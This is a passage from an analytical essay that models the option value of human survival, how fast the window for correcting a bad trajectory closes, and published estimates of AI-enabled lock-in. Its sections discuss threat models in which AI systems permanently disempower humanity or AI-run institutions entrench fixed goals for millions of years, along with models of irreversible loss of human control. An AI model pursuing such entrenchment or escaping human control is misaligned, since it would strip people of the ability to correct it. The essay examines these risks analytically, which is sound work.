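where the fraction is the chance that the future ends before a closed window reopens. Suppose the future has a mean length of a million years and the mean window is 10 years, which without reopening makes survival worth zero. If closed windows reopen after 1,000 years on average, the ten-year window is as good as one of about 10,000 years, and survival is worth nearly 50. If they reopen after 100,000 years, it is as good as a 110-year window, and survival is worth 31. If they reopen after a trillion years, reopening makes no practical difference.

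*Until the stars burn out*, an essay on how long an artificial general intelligence could keep a state of affairs locked in, suggests about the same range, with the chance of the lock-in ending between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion a year. If that chance is constant, the lock-in lasts for about its inverse, so a chance of 1 in a million a year gives about a million years. The higher chance is based on the 99.999 per cent reliability that engineers aim for in telephone and computer networks, which measures temporary faults, not permanent failure. The author calls the lower one a wild guess and treats the range as roughly a 50 per cent confidence interval.

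These figures may overstate r, because a lock-in can end without people regaining the ability to correct mistakes, and such endings should not count towards r. *AGI and lock-in* argues that the stored values of an AI-run institution could last for millions or billions of years, and that only a worldwide catastrophe or someone's intentional action could wipe them out. The catastrophe might leave nobody to correct mistakes, and the intentional action might come from a rival that imposes its own lock-in.

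On the other hand, *Until the stars burn out* notes that a locked-in state may be only a means to some further goal, and that the AI maintaining it may drop it after finding a more efficient way to reach that goal. Such a change could make the state better or worse, and any improvement would be due to luck rather than correction.

Assuming that harm builds up evenly could make the estimate of total harm too high or too low. A civilisation that spreads through space does far more good or harm later than at the start, so a few thousand bad years at the beginning may matter little. But the essay also points out that distant galaxies will move out of reach as the universe expands, so a long delay may permanently waste resources.

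### What the model leaves out

Except in the reopening version, the model ignores what happens between the start of a bad trajectory and its correction. With a 50-year mean window and the usual correction rate, that period lasts 25 years on average. This is negligible if the bad future would otherwise last a million years at a steady level of harm, but it matters to the people living through it and in a future that would have been short anyway. If the future's mean length is 1,000 years, about 5 per cent of the harm occurs before correction even when the window never closes, and survival is worth 47 in the example instead of 50.

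The model also treats the window as either open or shut. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, distinguishes losing that ability from having to pay more to use it. Restraining AI development is narrower than correcting a civilisation's whole course, but the same distinction applies. If a correction grew ten times more expensive each decade, it would remain technically possible, but at some point nobody would pay for it, and no particular date would mark the window's closing. The window might also close for only part of what matters. A lock-in might fix who holds power but leave people free to reduce the suffering that the system causes. If half of the loss from a bad trajectory could always be avoided, survival would be worth at least 20 in the example, however quickly the window closed.

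*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a window that closes gradually throughout. Institutions hand decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow and expensive, and each time they do, fewer people are left able to judge or contest the results. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding the lost capacity costs more than any institution is willing to spend. In Sahoo's simulations, people reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These dates are weak evidence about timing, because they come from a short workshop paper whose simulations use assumed parameters. The gradual decline is still worth modeling. If the correction rate falls in a straight line from 1 in 50 to zero over 20 years, people have the same chance of success as with 10 years at full ability,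 and survival is worth about 1. Treating the same 20 years as a fully open window would give 10.

The model also assumes that the times to correction and closing are independent. This is doubtful, since whatever makes a trajectory bad may also make its window close sooner. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, like Rozendal, predicts little careful reflection in the futures that worry people most. Data would not settle the matter. Koller and colleagues explain that observing which of two competing events came first cannot show whether their times are independent, because the later event never happens.

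They give the example of researchers who want to know how long people would live if nobody died of lung cancer. The answer depends on how the deaths are prevented. Better chemotherapy would prevent only the cancer deaths, while a campaign against smoking would also prevent heart disease. Similarly, how often people would correct a bad trajectory if the window stayed open depends on what keeps it open. Dividing power among many groups might slow the closing but also make it harder for them to agree on a correction. A powerful world authority might make corrections easy but also give whoever captures it the means to end them.

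More generally, c and k can change. *The Closing Window* argues that without deliberate action, governments may lose the option of restraint even if they widely agree at the time that they need it. It says this could result from trends such as the spread of AI chips to smaller countries, published methods for training models across scattered computers, and the automation of AI research. Governments could influence all of these trends. According to the paper, nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much.

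How fast people deploy AI probably affects both rates. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on regulating a firm whose technology may prove harmful, assumes that people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up risks making a dangerous technology irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper finds that a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only such policy a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

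Suppose that half of the 2 per cent correction rate comes from what people learn as time passes and half from what they learn through deployment, and that the 10 per cent closing rate comes entirely from deployment. Halving the speed of deployment then lowers the correction rate to 1.5 per cent and the closing rate to 5 per cent, which raises q from 0.17 to 0.23. Cutting the speed to a tenth raises q to 0.52, and survival is then worth about 21. If all the learning came from deployment, slowing down would leave q unchanged, because c and k would fall by the same proportion. If people learned mostly from deployment while the window closed mostly for unrelated reasons, such as a political struggle already under way, slowing down would lower q.

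## A published estimate of the option value of survival, and its critics

The models so far use invented numbers, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) offer an estimate in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They conclude that, on most moral views, efforts to prevent human extinction do more good than harm over the very long run. Option value is only a small part of their reason. They estimate it at 0.07, on an arbitrary scale where the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

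### What the figure counts

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "option value" only for a later decision not to settle space, or to stop settling it, because settlement would be bad. They focus on this decision because a settled universe could hold vastly more beings than Earth, so nearly all the expected good and harm lies in futures with settlement.

This definition covers stopping a bad course but not redirecting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that later people could also learn how to improve a bad future, but they think their estimates of how good the future will be already allow for that. A wider definition that counted redirection would give a figure above 0.07. They also note that a perfect calculation of expected value would already include option value, but they discuss it separately because people tend to overlook it.

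Later people could make a better decision than people today if they had better values, understood better what settlement would be like, or were more willing and able to act on moral reasons. One of these improvements might be enough for them to reach a better judgement. But to act on it and leave space empty, they would have to be good enough in all three respects. They might have to give up large economic gains, and every independent power would have to hold back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that a little progress doesn't help, because option value appears only above a threshold that may be quite high.

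If, for illustration, values, understanding, unselfishness and coordination each had a 70 per cent chance of being good enough, and the four were independent, the chance that all would be good enough is 24 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since a wise society is likely to be cooperative too, and that would raise the figure. Smaller corrections would also need less. For example, people who wanted better treatment for the artificial minds they had created would not have to persuade every power to give up space.

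Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that they modelled these considerations to get 0.07, but their article does not list the inputs, such as the chance that later people pass the threshold. The estimate can still be compared with an upper limit, which is the value of being able to stop every future worse than nothing. That power would be worth about 0.22 if the value of the future follows a bell curve centred on zero with their 90 per cent interval, or 0.25 if it is spread evenly between −1 and 1. So 0.07 is roughly 30 per cent of the upper limit.

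In the model of the last section, that corresponds to a chance of timely correction, q, of about 0.3. At a correction rate of 1 in 50 a year, the mean window would be roughly 20 years. These figures are only a translation of the published estimate, which has no dates in it. The translation also assumes that mild and severe bad futures are equally easy to stop, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not believe.

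On the bell curve, an option of this strength makes survival better than extinction for someone whose average estimate of the future's value is as low as about −0.08, but not for anyone much more pessimistic.

### Their example, worked through

A footnote in the article contains a small example with made-up numbers. It assumes two independent uncertainties, each with even odds. One is moral. After ideal reflection we might hold a downside-focused view, or a "balanced" view that also values creating good things. The other is about who will control the future. It might be good actors, who have exactly the preferences we would have after ideal reflection, or indifferent actors, who care about other things entirely. The values of settling space are these:

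| | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Downside-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

Without any option to stop, the average is −3.75. Good actors who discovered that the downside-focused view was right would not settle space, so the −10 becomes 0. Indifferent actors would act as before. The option therefore raises the average by 2.5, to −1.25, but survival still comes out slightly worse than extinction.

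If somebody could stop all three bad futures, the average would be 25, a gain of 28.75. The option provides less than 9 per cent of that gain, although it removes one of the three bad futures. Most of the gain, 25 of the 28.75, would come from stopping the worst future, in which indifferent actors are in control and the downside-focused view is right. As in the extension of Burri's model, nobody can stop the worst future.

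The 2.5 figure also depends on good actors being certain to learn the truth in time. They are at first unsure which moral view is right, and they could lose control before they work it out. If they have an even chance of working it out in time, the option adds 1.25 and survival is worth −2.5.

This option has little effect on the overall verdict. If the moral odds are kept even, good actors need more than a 54 per cent chance of control for survival to beat extinction without the option, and more than 51 per cent with it. But if there were even a 5 per cent chance that someone could stop a future controlled by indifferent actors, survival would break even at the original odds. The conclusion that option value is small depends heavily on setting that chance at zero.

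The result also depends on the −10, which assumes that good actors would do little harm even if they settled space under a mistaken moral view. If it were −100, survival without the option would be worth −26.25, and the option would be worth 25. Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend the assumption by arguing that people good enough to refrain from settling space for moral reasons would probably settle it in a relatively good way. That is plausible for people who make small mistakes, but less convincing for the conscientious builders of an unconscious civilisation in Bostrom's example, who could lose nearly everything of value through one wrong theory.

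### Why choice may be missing where it is most needed

Several writers have turned this pattern into a general criticism of the argument from option value. Rozendal argues, as described earlier, that people able and willing to change a bad future would rarely find themselves in one. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* adds that even in those rare cases, a wise group able to end a bad future should choose extinction only if it had no way to improve matters, and a group with that much power would usually have one.

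Lukas Gloor makes a related argument in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which Oswald-Drummond quotes at length in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. Gloor considers the advice to prevent extinction now and leave moral philosophy to our descendants. If careful, open-minded altruists end up in charge and come to accept a downside-focused view, they will act on it. But a future with such people in charge is the one where downside-focused work is least needed from us. Gloor worries that events may accidentally pass a point of no return, after which compassionate people no longer have control.

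Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from agents who are indifferent or malicious, and they think indifference is much more likely. An agent could care about a vast number of things, so its values are far more likely to be unrelated to ours than exactly opposed. Indifferent agents cause harm as a side effect. Factory farming, for example, exists because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer.

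Anthony DiGiovanni, whose *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* Oswald-Drummond also quotes, describes two ways people could lose the choice. (S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.) AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. Or people might begin settling other star systems before thinking collectively about their values, and the distances between settlements could then make it very hard for them to act together. The settlers might still be free and each colony able to reform itself, but nobody could correct the civilization as a whole. In the model, this dispersal would mainly lower the correction rate.

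### Separating a real effect from hindsight

Oswald-Drummond doubts that the inhabitants of a dystopia would be able and motivated to end it, and asks, "If they did, why would these worlds be so dystopian?" Part of the answer is that a bad trajectory that people correct in its tenth year never becomes a dystopia. If 100 civilisations started badly and 90 corrected themselves, an observer who studied only the other ten would find that none of them could change course, and might wrongly conclude that the option to do so was worthless.

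So the option's value depends on q, counted from the start of the trajectory, and can't be settled just by noting that the worst long-run futures lack the choice. The simple model gave bad trajectories the same window as good ones, but Gloor's accidents, DiGiovanni's disempowering AI and the indifferent actors of Brauner and Grosse-Holz are all reasons to expect bad trajectories to have a shorter one.

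With the two window lengths used earlier, 5 years and 495 years, q was 0.50 and survival was worth 20, assuming that window length was independent of the trajectory's quality. If instead every bad trajectory has the 5-year window and every good one has the 495-year window, the average window is the same, but q is only 0.09 and survival is worth −4.5. The long windows don't improve the result, because they belong to trajectories that do not need correcting.

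The link need not be so strict, and how strict it has to be depends on the stakes. This is the share of bad trajectories that must have the short window before survival becomes worse than extinction, if good and bad trajectories are equally likely and a good one is worth 100:

| Loss from a bad trajectory | Share with a 5-year window at which survival breaks even |
|---|---|
| 120 | 91 per cent |
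| 300 | 30 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1 per cent |

Someone who weighs good and bad outcomes about equally can accept that most bad futures quickly become impossible to correct and still find that the option value is enough to favour survival. On a strongly downside-focused view, a small minority of such futures is enough to outweigh it. The most insistent critics are mainly concerned with downside-focused views, so they need to show only that a few bad futures quickly become impossible to correct. To persuade people who weigh good and bad outcomes about equally, they would have to show that nearly all do, but they describe mechanisms without estimating how common those mechanisms are.

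### Where the option keeps its value

Gloor attacks what he calls the naive version of the argument, but thinks a better version still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". The most straightforward of his three reasons is that some downside risk will remain even after long reflection, so careful successors will still have something to do.

Another is that our descendants will know more about the world. Gloor mentions infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in a universe that may contain infinitely many beings, and anthropics, the study of what to infer from one's own existence as an observer. Progress on these questions might show that the greatest downside risks come from failing to act, for example to reduce suffering that already exists elsewhere, which an extinct civilisation could not do.

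The third reason applies to people who are unsure whether they would, on reflection, adopt an upside-focused view, one that gives great weight to creating good things. If reflection leads them there, it probably leads many others there too, and a future full of people with that view will contain more of what it values. By upside-focused standards, the future might be worth 100 if most people come to share those standards and 20 if they don't, which averages 60 if the two outcomes are equally likely. But someone who is unsure now would care about those standards mainly in the worlds where the future is worth 100, so valuing it at 60 today understates the case for preserving it.

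Some people had claimed that option value makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone with only a 1 to 20 per cent credence in upside-focused views. Gloor rejects this claim, but thinks option value becomes highly relevant once that credence is reasonably large.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the option's value depends on the source of a person's doubt. Later people can settle moral doubt by reflecting, and will act on the answer if they are good, but they cannot help someone who worries that the people in charge won't be good. In the footnote's example, if good actors are certain to be in control and only the moral question is open, survival is worth 45 without the option and 50 with it, so the option prevents all the possible harm. If the balanced view is certainly right and the only question is who will be in control, survival is worth 47.5 with or without the option.

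A person with a settled moral view has less to gain from the option value of survival, since later people can teach them only facts. A person with very unusual values may gain less still, because even thoughtful and altruistic successors will sometimes do the opposite of what that person wants.

One commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* takes this last worry further and doubts that futures controlled by humans would be good, even if people reflected first. People might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, endorse harsh retribution, or value free will above preventing harm. The commenter thinks that the argument works best for someone who will personally hold the option, and that humanity as a whole is a very different agent. In the footnote's terms, good actors may be much rarer than one in two.

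Brauner answers a similar objection in a forum thread, *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*. A participant imagines humanity divided into three equal factions, who prize liberty, earned reward and pure bliss. Each faction would regard a universe devoted to another's ideal as worse than extinction. Brauner asks whether people should be less sure of their own values if two-thirds of humanity disagrees after careful thought. He also thinks the factions would do better to compromise than to fight until one could impose its ideal. The participant agrees that compromise would be better, but doubts that any stable arrangement would secure it between groups whose values differ so deeply. Timing matters here because factions can reach a compromise while all of them still have power, but a faction that has lost its power has little to offer.

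### Grounds that do not need a later choice

Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not base their case for preventing extinction on option value, so the criticism does not affect most of that case. Brauner writes in the same thread that he considers the later parts of the article more robust than its forecast of what future agents will want.

One of those parts questions whether extinction is worth zero, as every calculation so far has assumed. The successor species mentioned in the opening section, or extraterrestrials, might settle the space that humans would have settled. Write p for the chance of that. The value of preventing extinction is then

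value of human settlement − p × value of settlement by others

Suppose a pessimist values human settlement of space at −20 and settlement by others at −30, because others are less likely to share human values. If the probability p that others settle space after human extinction is 0.4, extinction is worth −12, and survival is worse than extinction by 8 instead of 20. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow that alien values might be so different from ours that alien settlement would look nearly neutral to us, which would make the adjustment smaller. For optimists, the adjustment can raise or lower the value of survival relative to extinction. The adjustment is largest when an AI causes extinction and then settles space itself, since p is then close to 1.

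They also suggest that the universe may already contain suffering that a surviving humanity could relieve. In what they call wild guesses, they put the chance that the universe is already full of beings that matter at 20 per cent, and assume that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on helping them. If altruists command 39 of every 40 units spent on moral ends, and people with opposite values command the other one, then on average about 5 per cent of the total goes to reducing existing harm and 2.5 per cent to creating new harm. On these numbers, survival reduces suffering overall, even on a downside-focused view.

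Brauner and Grosse-Holz regard the 5 per cent as an upper bound, because altruists might run out of suffering to relieve. The result is also fragile, since survival would increase suffering if people with opposite values controlled more than about 5 per cent of the resources, rather than the 2.5 per cent assumed. The estimate also assumes that self-interested spending, which may be most of the total, has no effect on average. And altruists can relieve suffering only if they have some control over the future, so this reason to value survival shares part of the weakness of option value.

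A pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and efforts to prevent extinction also reduce the risk of these smaller catastrophes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear that a world recovering from such a disaster might develop artificial general intelligence in an arms race, with bad results that nobody could correct afterwards. They roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction itself. Many of the same efforts also promote cooperation between states.

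Even so, they think that for someone whose view is strongly downside-focused, firmly settled and very unusual, targeted work against extinction is probably unexciting or neutral. Such a person would, they think, probably still have reason to prevent extinction caused by AI. Overall, they call work against extinction robustly positive only for causes other than AI.

### An open future can also get worse

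Magnus Vinding points out, in a comment on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, that keeping options open also entails "option disvalue", such as the chance of losing control and ending up in a worst-case future. The version of the model in which good trajectories can go bad already allows for ordinary decline, but Vinding is concerned with something rarer and much more severe.

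In the worked example from the last section, survival was worth 20 with a 50-year mean window. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance, in each year that the window is open, of falling permanently into a future worth −1,000, the value of survival drops to −18, although the chance that this ever happens is under 4 per cent. That is worse than the −10 survival would be worth if the window had closed at once.

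Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider it very unlikely that their kind of option value could be negative. For that to happen, later people who gave up space on moral grounds would have to do so mainly in the cases where settlement would have been good. Their claim is compatible with Vinding's because it covers a single choice, whereas his covers everything that might happen while the future remains open. If an estimate of the future's value already includes the chance that humans lose control, as the −100 in the footnote's example does, also subtracting option disvalue would count the same danger twice.

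The same danger makes lock-in harder to judge. In a reply to another commenter, Oswald-Drummond notes that an undesirable lock-in might prevent something even worse. With the numbers above, a regime that locked the world in at a value of −10, with no chance of improvement, would still be better than the 50-year window.

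## Estimates of when lock-in happens and how long it lasts

The worked examples so far have used invented closing rates. Several writers have published estimates that could replace them, though none are based on measurements. These writers consider what advanced AI would let people do, then judge how likely people are to do it. Some estimate how long a lock-in would last, which bears on how often a closed window reopens. Others estimate the chance that a lock-in begins at all, which bears on the closing rate.

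### How long an AI-run institution could last

The longest durations come from *AGI and lock-in* (2022), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They went through the ways such an institution could end, looked for a remedy for each, and considered which threats remained, but did not estimate a yearly rate of failure.

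Error correction can keep stored values intact, but AI systems also have to learn, which might change their values. To limit this, the institution could reset its systems often. It could also put each hard decision to many systems with slightly different histories and follow the majority, so that random drift cancels out. In the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt philosophy. The three researchers think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

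Natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for a few years, and an institution with other sources of energy could survive that. A dominant institution could also build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else and monitor potential rivals with few resources. The remaining threats are alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and perhaps some physical event that affects the whole universe. These would not matter for roughly trillions of years.

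The claim is about what is feasible, and it assumes that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. The longest durations also require a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. The paper leaves open whether many people would want this. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that they could not later change. But a stable order might also arise with little effort if people stopped dying and no new inventions upset the balance of power.

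Shared errors of reasoning are harder to rule out than random drift. One of the institution's systems might find an argument that seems to show a better way of serving the founders' aims, but is convincing only because of a flaw that all the systems share. A majority vote would not catch the error, and a filter against bad reasoning might have the same flaw.

If closed windows last for millions of years, reopening helps little. If the future and a closed window both last a million years on average, reopening only halves the effective closing rate under the formula for windows that reopen, so a mean window of 10 years becomes as good as one of 20. Survival is then worth about 7 in the simple model's worked example.

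The yearly chance that a lock-in ends also changes over time, which a single average doesn't show. *Until the stars burn out* suggests that this chance starts relatively high, while the AI is weak and has competitors on Earth. The chance then falls as the AI expands into space and its technology matures, and rises again if the AI meets other civilisations.

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might fix the shape of society for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it. He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have always upset rulers' plans, including natural events and a government's limited knowledge of what its people are doing. He is much less sure that it would remove competition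 between societies, a point that the economist Robin Hanson pressed against him on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson later objected, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that the phrase "value lock-in" mixes up different things.

Competition might end for several reasons. The first society to automate science might get centuries ahead of the others within months, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. If competition persists, Karnofsky thinks it could also produce a predictable future, in which beings do little except work and fight for resources because any that did otherwise would lose out. Societies could not correct their course even without a regime stopping them, because any that paused to improve matters would fall behind. An estimate of lock-in that counts only regimes would leave out this possibility.

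Karnofsky also points out that a society that rejects lock-in has to keep rejecting it, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to make it permanent. So even a free society may face some chance of lock-in every year, unless it protects itself against later changes of mind.

### A third of the variance this century

William MacAskill gives the estimate closest to a probability that the window for correcting mistakes will close. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from events other than human extinction or AI taking control from humans. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread, so he expects the long-run futures still possible in 2100 to differ less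 in value than those possible today.

He is answering the objection that anything people do now, short of preventing extinction, will wash out over time. His reply is a list of mechanisms:

- AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely
- rulers who do not age
- people who can choose the values of the next generation, or fix their own beliefs so that no evidence could change them
- a single dominant power
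- a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that whoever first holds territory keeps it

The last of these could apply to whole star systems. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

In the simple model, a dominant power would close the window for correcting mistakes by making resistance hopeless. Designed citizens, a danger Rozendal also raised, would lower the correction rate. MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship would be more likely to rely on such citizens than on terror.

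He assumes that AI will drive explosive technological progress, so that society passes through all this within years or decades. He relies on the forecasting site Metaculus for the date of AI, which put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 90 per cent. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, begins within ten years at more than one in three. He says he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will happen. The third is an overall judgement; he does not build it up from probabilities for each mechanism.

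Variance can also fall without any loss of choice. In the worked example, the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −120, which gives a variance of 12,100. If there is a one-third chance that events before 2100 settle the outcome for good, and otherwise nothing changes, the expected variance falls by a third. It falls by about as much if events are certain to shift the odds of a good outcome to either 79 per cent or 21 per cent, with each shift equally likely. In this second case the outcome remains unsettled, and people on the worse path can still change course.

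MacAskill's example is of this second kind. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence was created, the system of government might still change dramatically over time, but he thinks which country won would affect how well the future could be expected to go.

### Power that secures more power

MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin before the technology for it exists. Suppose the leaders of a world government can entrench themselves well enough that they will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders could also go from entrenching their hold on office to entrenching particular laws.

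Whether this leads to permanence depends on how the chance of losing power changes from term to term. Suppose it is 20 per cent in the first term and halves each time. The chance of never losing power is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …

which settles at about 0.65. If it stays at 20 per cent, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × …, which shrinks towards zero, and the regime is certain to fall eventually. More generally, permanence requires the chances for all the terms to add up to a finite number. Halving from 20 per cent, they add up to 40 per cent.

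Even a regime with a 50 per cent chance of falling in its first term has a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever if that risk halves each term.

A regime can also do permanent damage without lasting forever. Because the terms double in length, a regime with a constant 20 per cent risk of losing power each term still has about a 23 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting a million. If the risk declines more slowly, from 20 per cent to 10, then 6.7, then 5 and so on, the regime is also certain to lose power eventually, but it has a 47 per cent chance of surviving twenty terms, or about 10 million years.

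In the halving case, the regime has a 35 per cent chance of ever falling, and nearly 32 of those percentage points come in the first 70 years. If it survives that long, it has only a 5 per cent chance of ever losing power. This matches the pattern that *Until the stars burn out* suggests for the start of a lock-in, but differs from the simple model, which has a constant reopening rate.

MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, because AGI may be only years or decades away. He suggests that the American founders may have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds the resulting institutions on liberal principles. In the simple model, the window for correction might therefore be closed from the start. If there were a 10 per cent chance that events had settled the outcome before transformative AI arrived, the chance of timely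 correction, q, would be a tenth lower than the formula gives.

The process can also work in favour of correction. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines the leading country pausing frontier AI development for one month. At the end of the month, its leaders may see that they need another, and then several more. Or a global convention might adopt a constitution that lasts a year, to give delegates time to write a better one. By the same arithmetic, if the chance that an extension fails is 20 per cent at first and halves each time, the pause has a 65 per cent chance of lasting as long as people want it. But if rivals catch up during the pause, the pressure to abandon it will grow, and the chance of failure could rise with each extension.

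### From a third to a closing rate

Using MacAskill's estimate in the simple model requires the strong assumption, which he does not make, that a one-third fall in variance means a one-third chance that the window closes completely. In the two-outcome example, this is the highest chance of full closure that fits his figure. The calculation also assumes that the century is the hundred years starting with transformative AI, and that a window still open at the end never closes.

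If a one-third chance of closure over a hundred years is spread evenly, the closing rate is about 0.4 per cent a year, and with a correction rate of 1 in 50 a year, q is 0.85. If all the risk falls in the first decade, the closing rate is about 4 per cent a year for those ten years, and q is 0.70. The table also includes a two-thirds chance of closure, and the case in which all the risk falls in the last decade.

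| When the window is at risk | q, if the chance of closing is one third | Value of survival | q, if the chance is two thirds | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decade only | 0.70 | 32 | 0.38 | 13 |
| Evenly over the century | 0.85 | 41 | 0.66 | 30 |
| Last decade only | 0.95 | 47 | 0.90 | 44 |

The timing of lock-in matters as much as its total probability. A one-third chance of lock-in concentrated in the first decade does as much damage as a 60 per cent chance spread over the century. Even a two-thirds chance does little damage if it falls only in the last decade, because most bad trajectories will have been corrected by then.

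The right-hand columns also show what happens if closure happens only on bad trajectories. In that case, if half of all trajectories are bad and the overall chance of closure is one third, a bad trajectory has a two-thirds chance of closure.

Two other adjustments would move the closing rate in opposite directions. MacAskill's one-in-three estimate includes extinction, which should be excluded from a closing rate for survivors. He attributes most of that chance, and so more than one in six, to events other than extinction or AI takeover. If the chance of closure were only one in six, q would be 0.85 even with all the risk in the first decade. His estimate also allows for AGI not arriving this century. If all closures depend on AGI and it has a 90 per cent chance of arriving this century, the chance of closure once it arrives is 37 per cent, not 33.

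### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill's other work suggests that the first row of the table deserves the most attention. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about the paper, MacAskill asks listeners to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. On this timeline, the bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the real crisis, thought that leaders with only 24 hours to decide would probably have taken much riskier actions.

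MacAskill mainly argues that human reasoning and institutions do not speed up to match AI-driven change. He expects companies to hand decisions to AI quickly, but governments to be slower because of privacy rules, procurement and doubts about whether it is legitimate to give political power to machines. He also argues that AI could not speed up the gathering of some evidence, such as a trial of how diet in early life affects lifespan, which would take about 70 years.

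The first row of the table shows the effect of this mismatch. If the risk of closure follows technology, so that a century's worth arrives in ten years, while people keep correcting mistakes at the usual rate, q is 0.70. If people also corrected mistakes ten times faster during that decade, q would return to 0.85.

This is a mild version of the problem, because the total chance of closure is only a third. MacAskill thinks progress might be much faster still, perhaps a thousand years' worth in a decade. He recommends slowing the intelligence explosion and acknowledges that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his views about AI.

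### Probabilities for particular kinds of lock-in

Other published numbers cover only one kind of lock-in. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* estimates the chance that a totalitarian regime entrenches itself for many millennia or for ever. Over roughly the next century, it puts the chance that technology makes this possible at 25 per cent, the chance that someone then tries at 25 per cent, and the chance that they succeed at 5 per cent. Their product is 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours calls this a rough calculation and says it is very unsure of all the inputs.

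It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent a century, close to the first estimate, although Caplan requires the regime to last only a thousand years.

MacAskill's estimate of one third is about a hundred times larger than 80,000 Hours' figure. Much of the gap comes from what each figure counts. MacAskill includes a dominant democracy, the division of space among several powers, and people who fix their own beliefs, none of which need involve totalitarianism. The two also seem to disagree about how people would behave. 80,000 Hours gives only a one-in-four chance that anyone would try to entrench their rule, and expects the rest of the world to resist. MacAskill thinks an attempt is fairly likely because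 rulers have so often tried to hold on to power. If the chance of an attempt were 90 per cent and the chance of success 50 per cent, 80,000 Hours' method would give 11 per cent.

*David Althaus's Shortform*, a forum post, reports the 80,000 Hours figure as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the figure in the current article. 80,000 Hours has revised the article since publishing it, which may explain the difference. Althaus thinks the danger is considerably higher, but he means the danger of a totalitarian regime controlling a non-trivial part of humanity's future, while the 80,000 Hours figure is for control of the whole world.

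Wikis that seem to be machine-written give larger and more exact-looking numbers. *Lock-in Probability Model* gives a 5 to 15 per cent chance of a totalitarian surveillance state by 2050, with a "reversibility window" of 5 to 10 years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI training locks in values, with a window of 3 to 7 years. The page attributes its figures only to "expert assessments" from three organisations, without linking any figure to a particular assessment. Its source list includes the 80,000 Hours article and *AGI and lock-in*, but neither contains these numbers. The 80,000 Hours estimate is well below the page's range for totalitarianism, even though it covers a century instead of about 25 years. The simple model needs a length for each kind of window, but the lengths given here have no traceable origin, which makes them unsuitable as estimates.

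### Models that draw the curve

No published model seems to estimate, year by year, how likely people are to be able to change a bad course after transformative AI. The closest is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) by the economist Li Gan, which models the monthly hazard of one way people could lose that ability, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance that the loss happens in a given month if it has not happened already.

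The model covers an 18-month takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the total chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Part of this risk builds up with each month that a capable AI is in use, and the rest with each advance to a stronger one. The risk rises with capability, which grows slowly at first and fast at the end because better AIs speed up the research that produces their successors.

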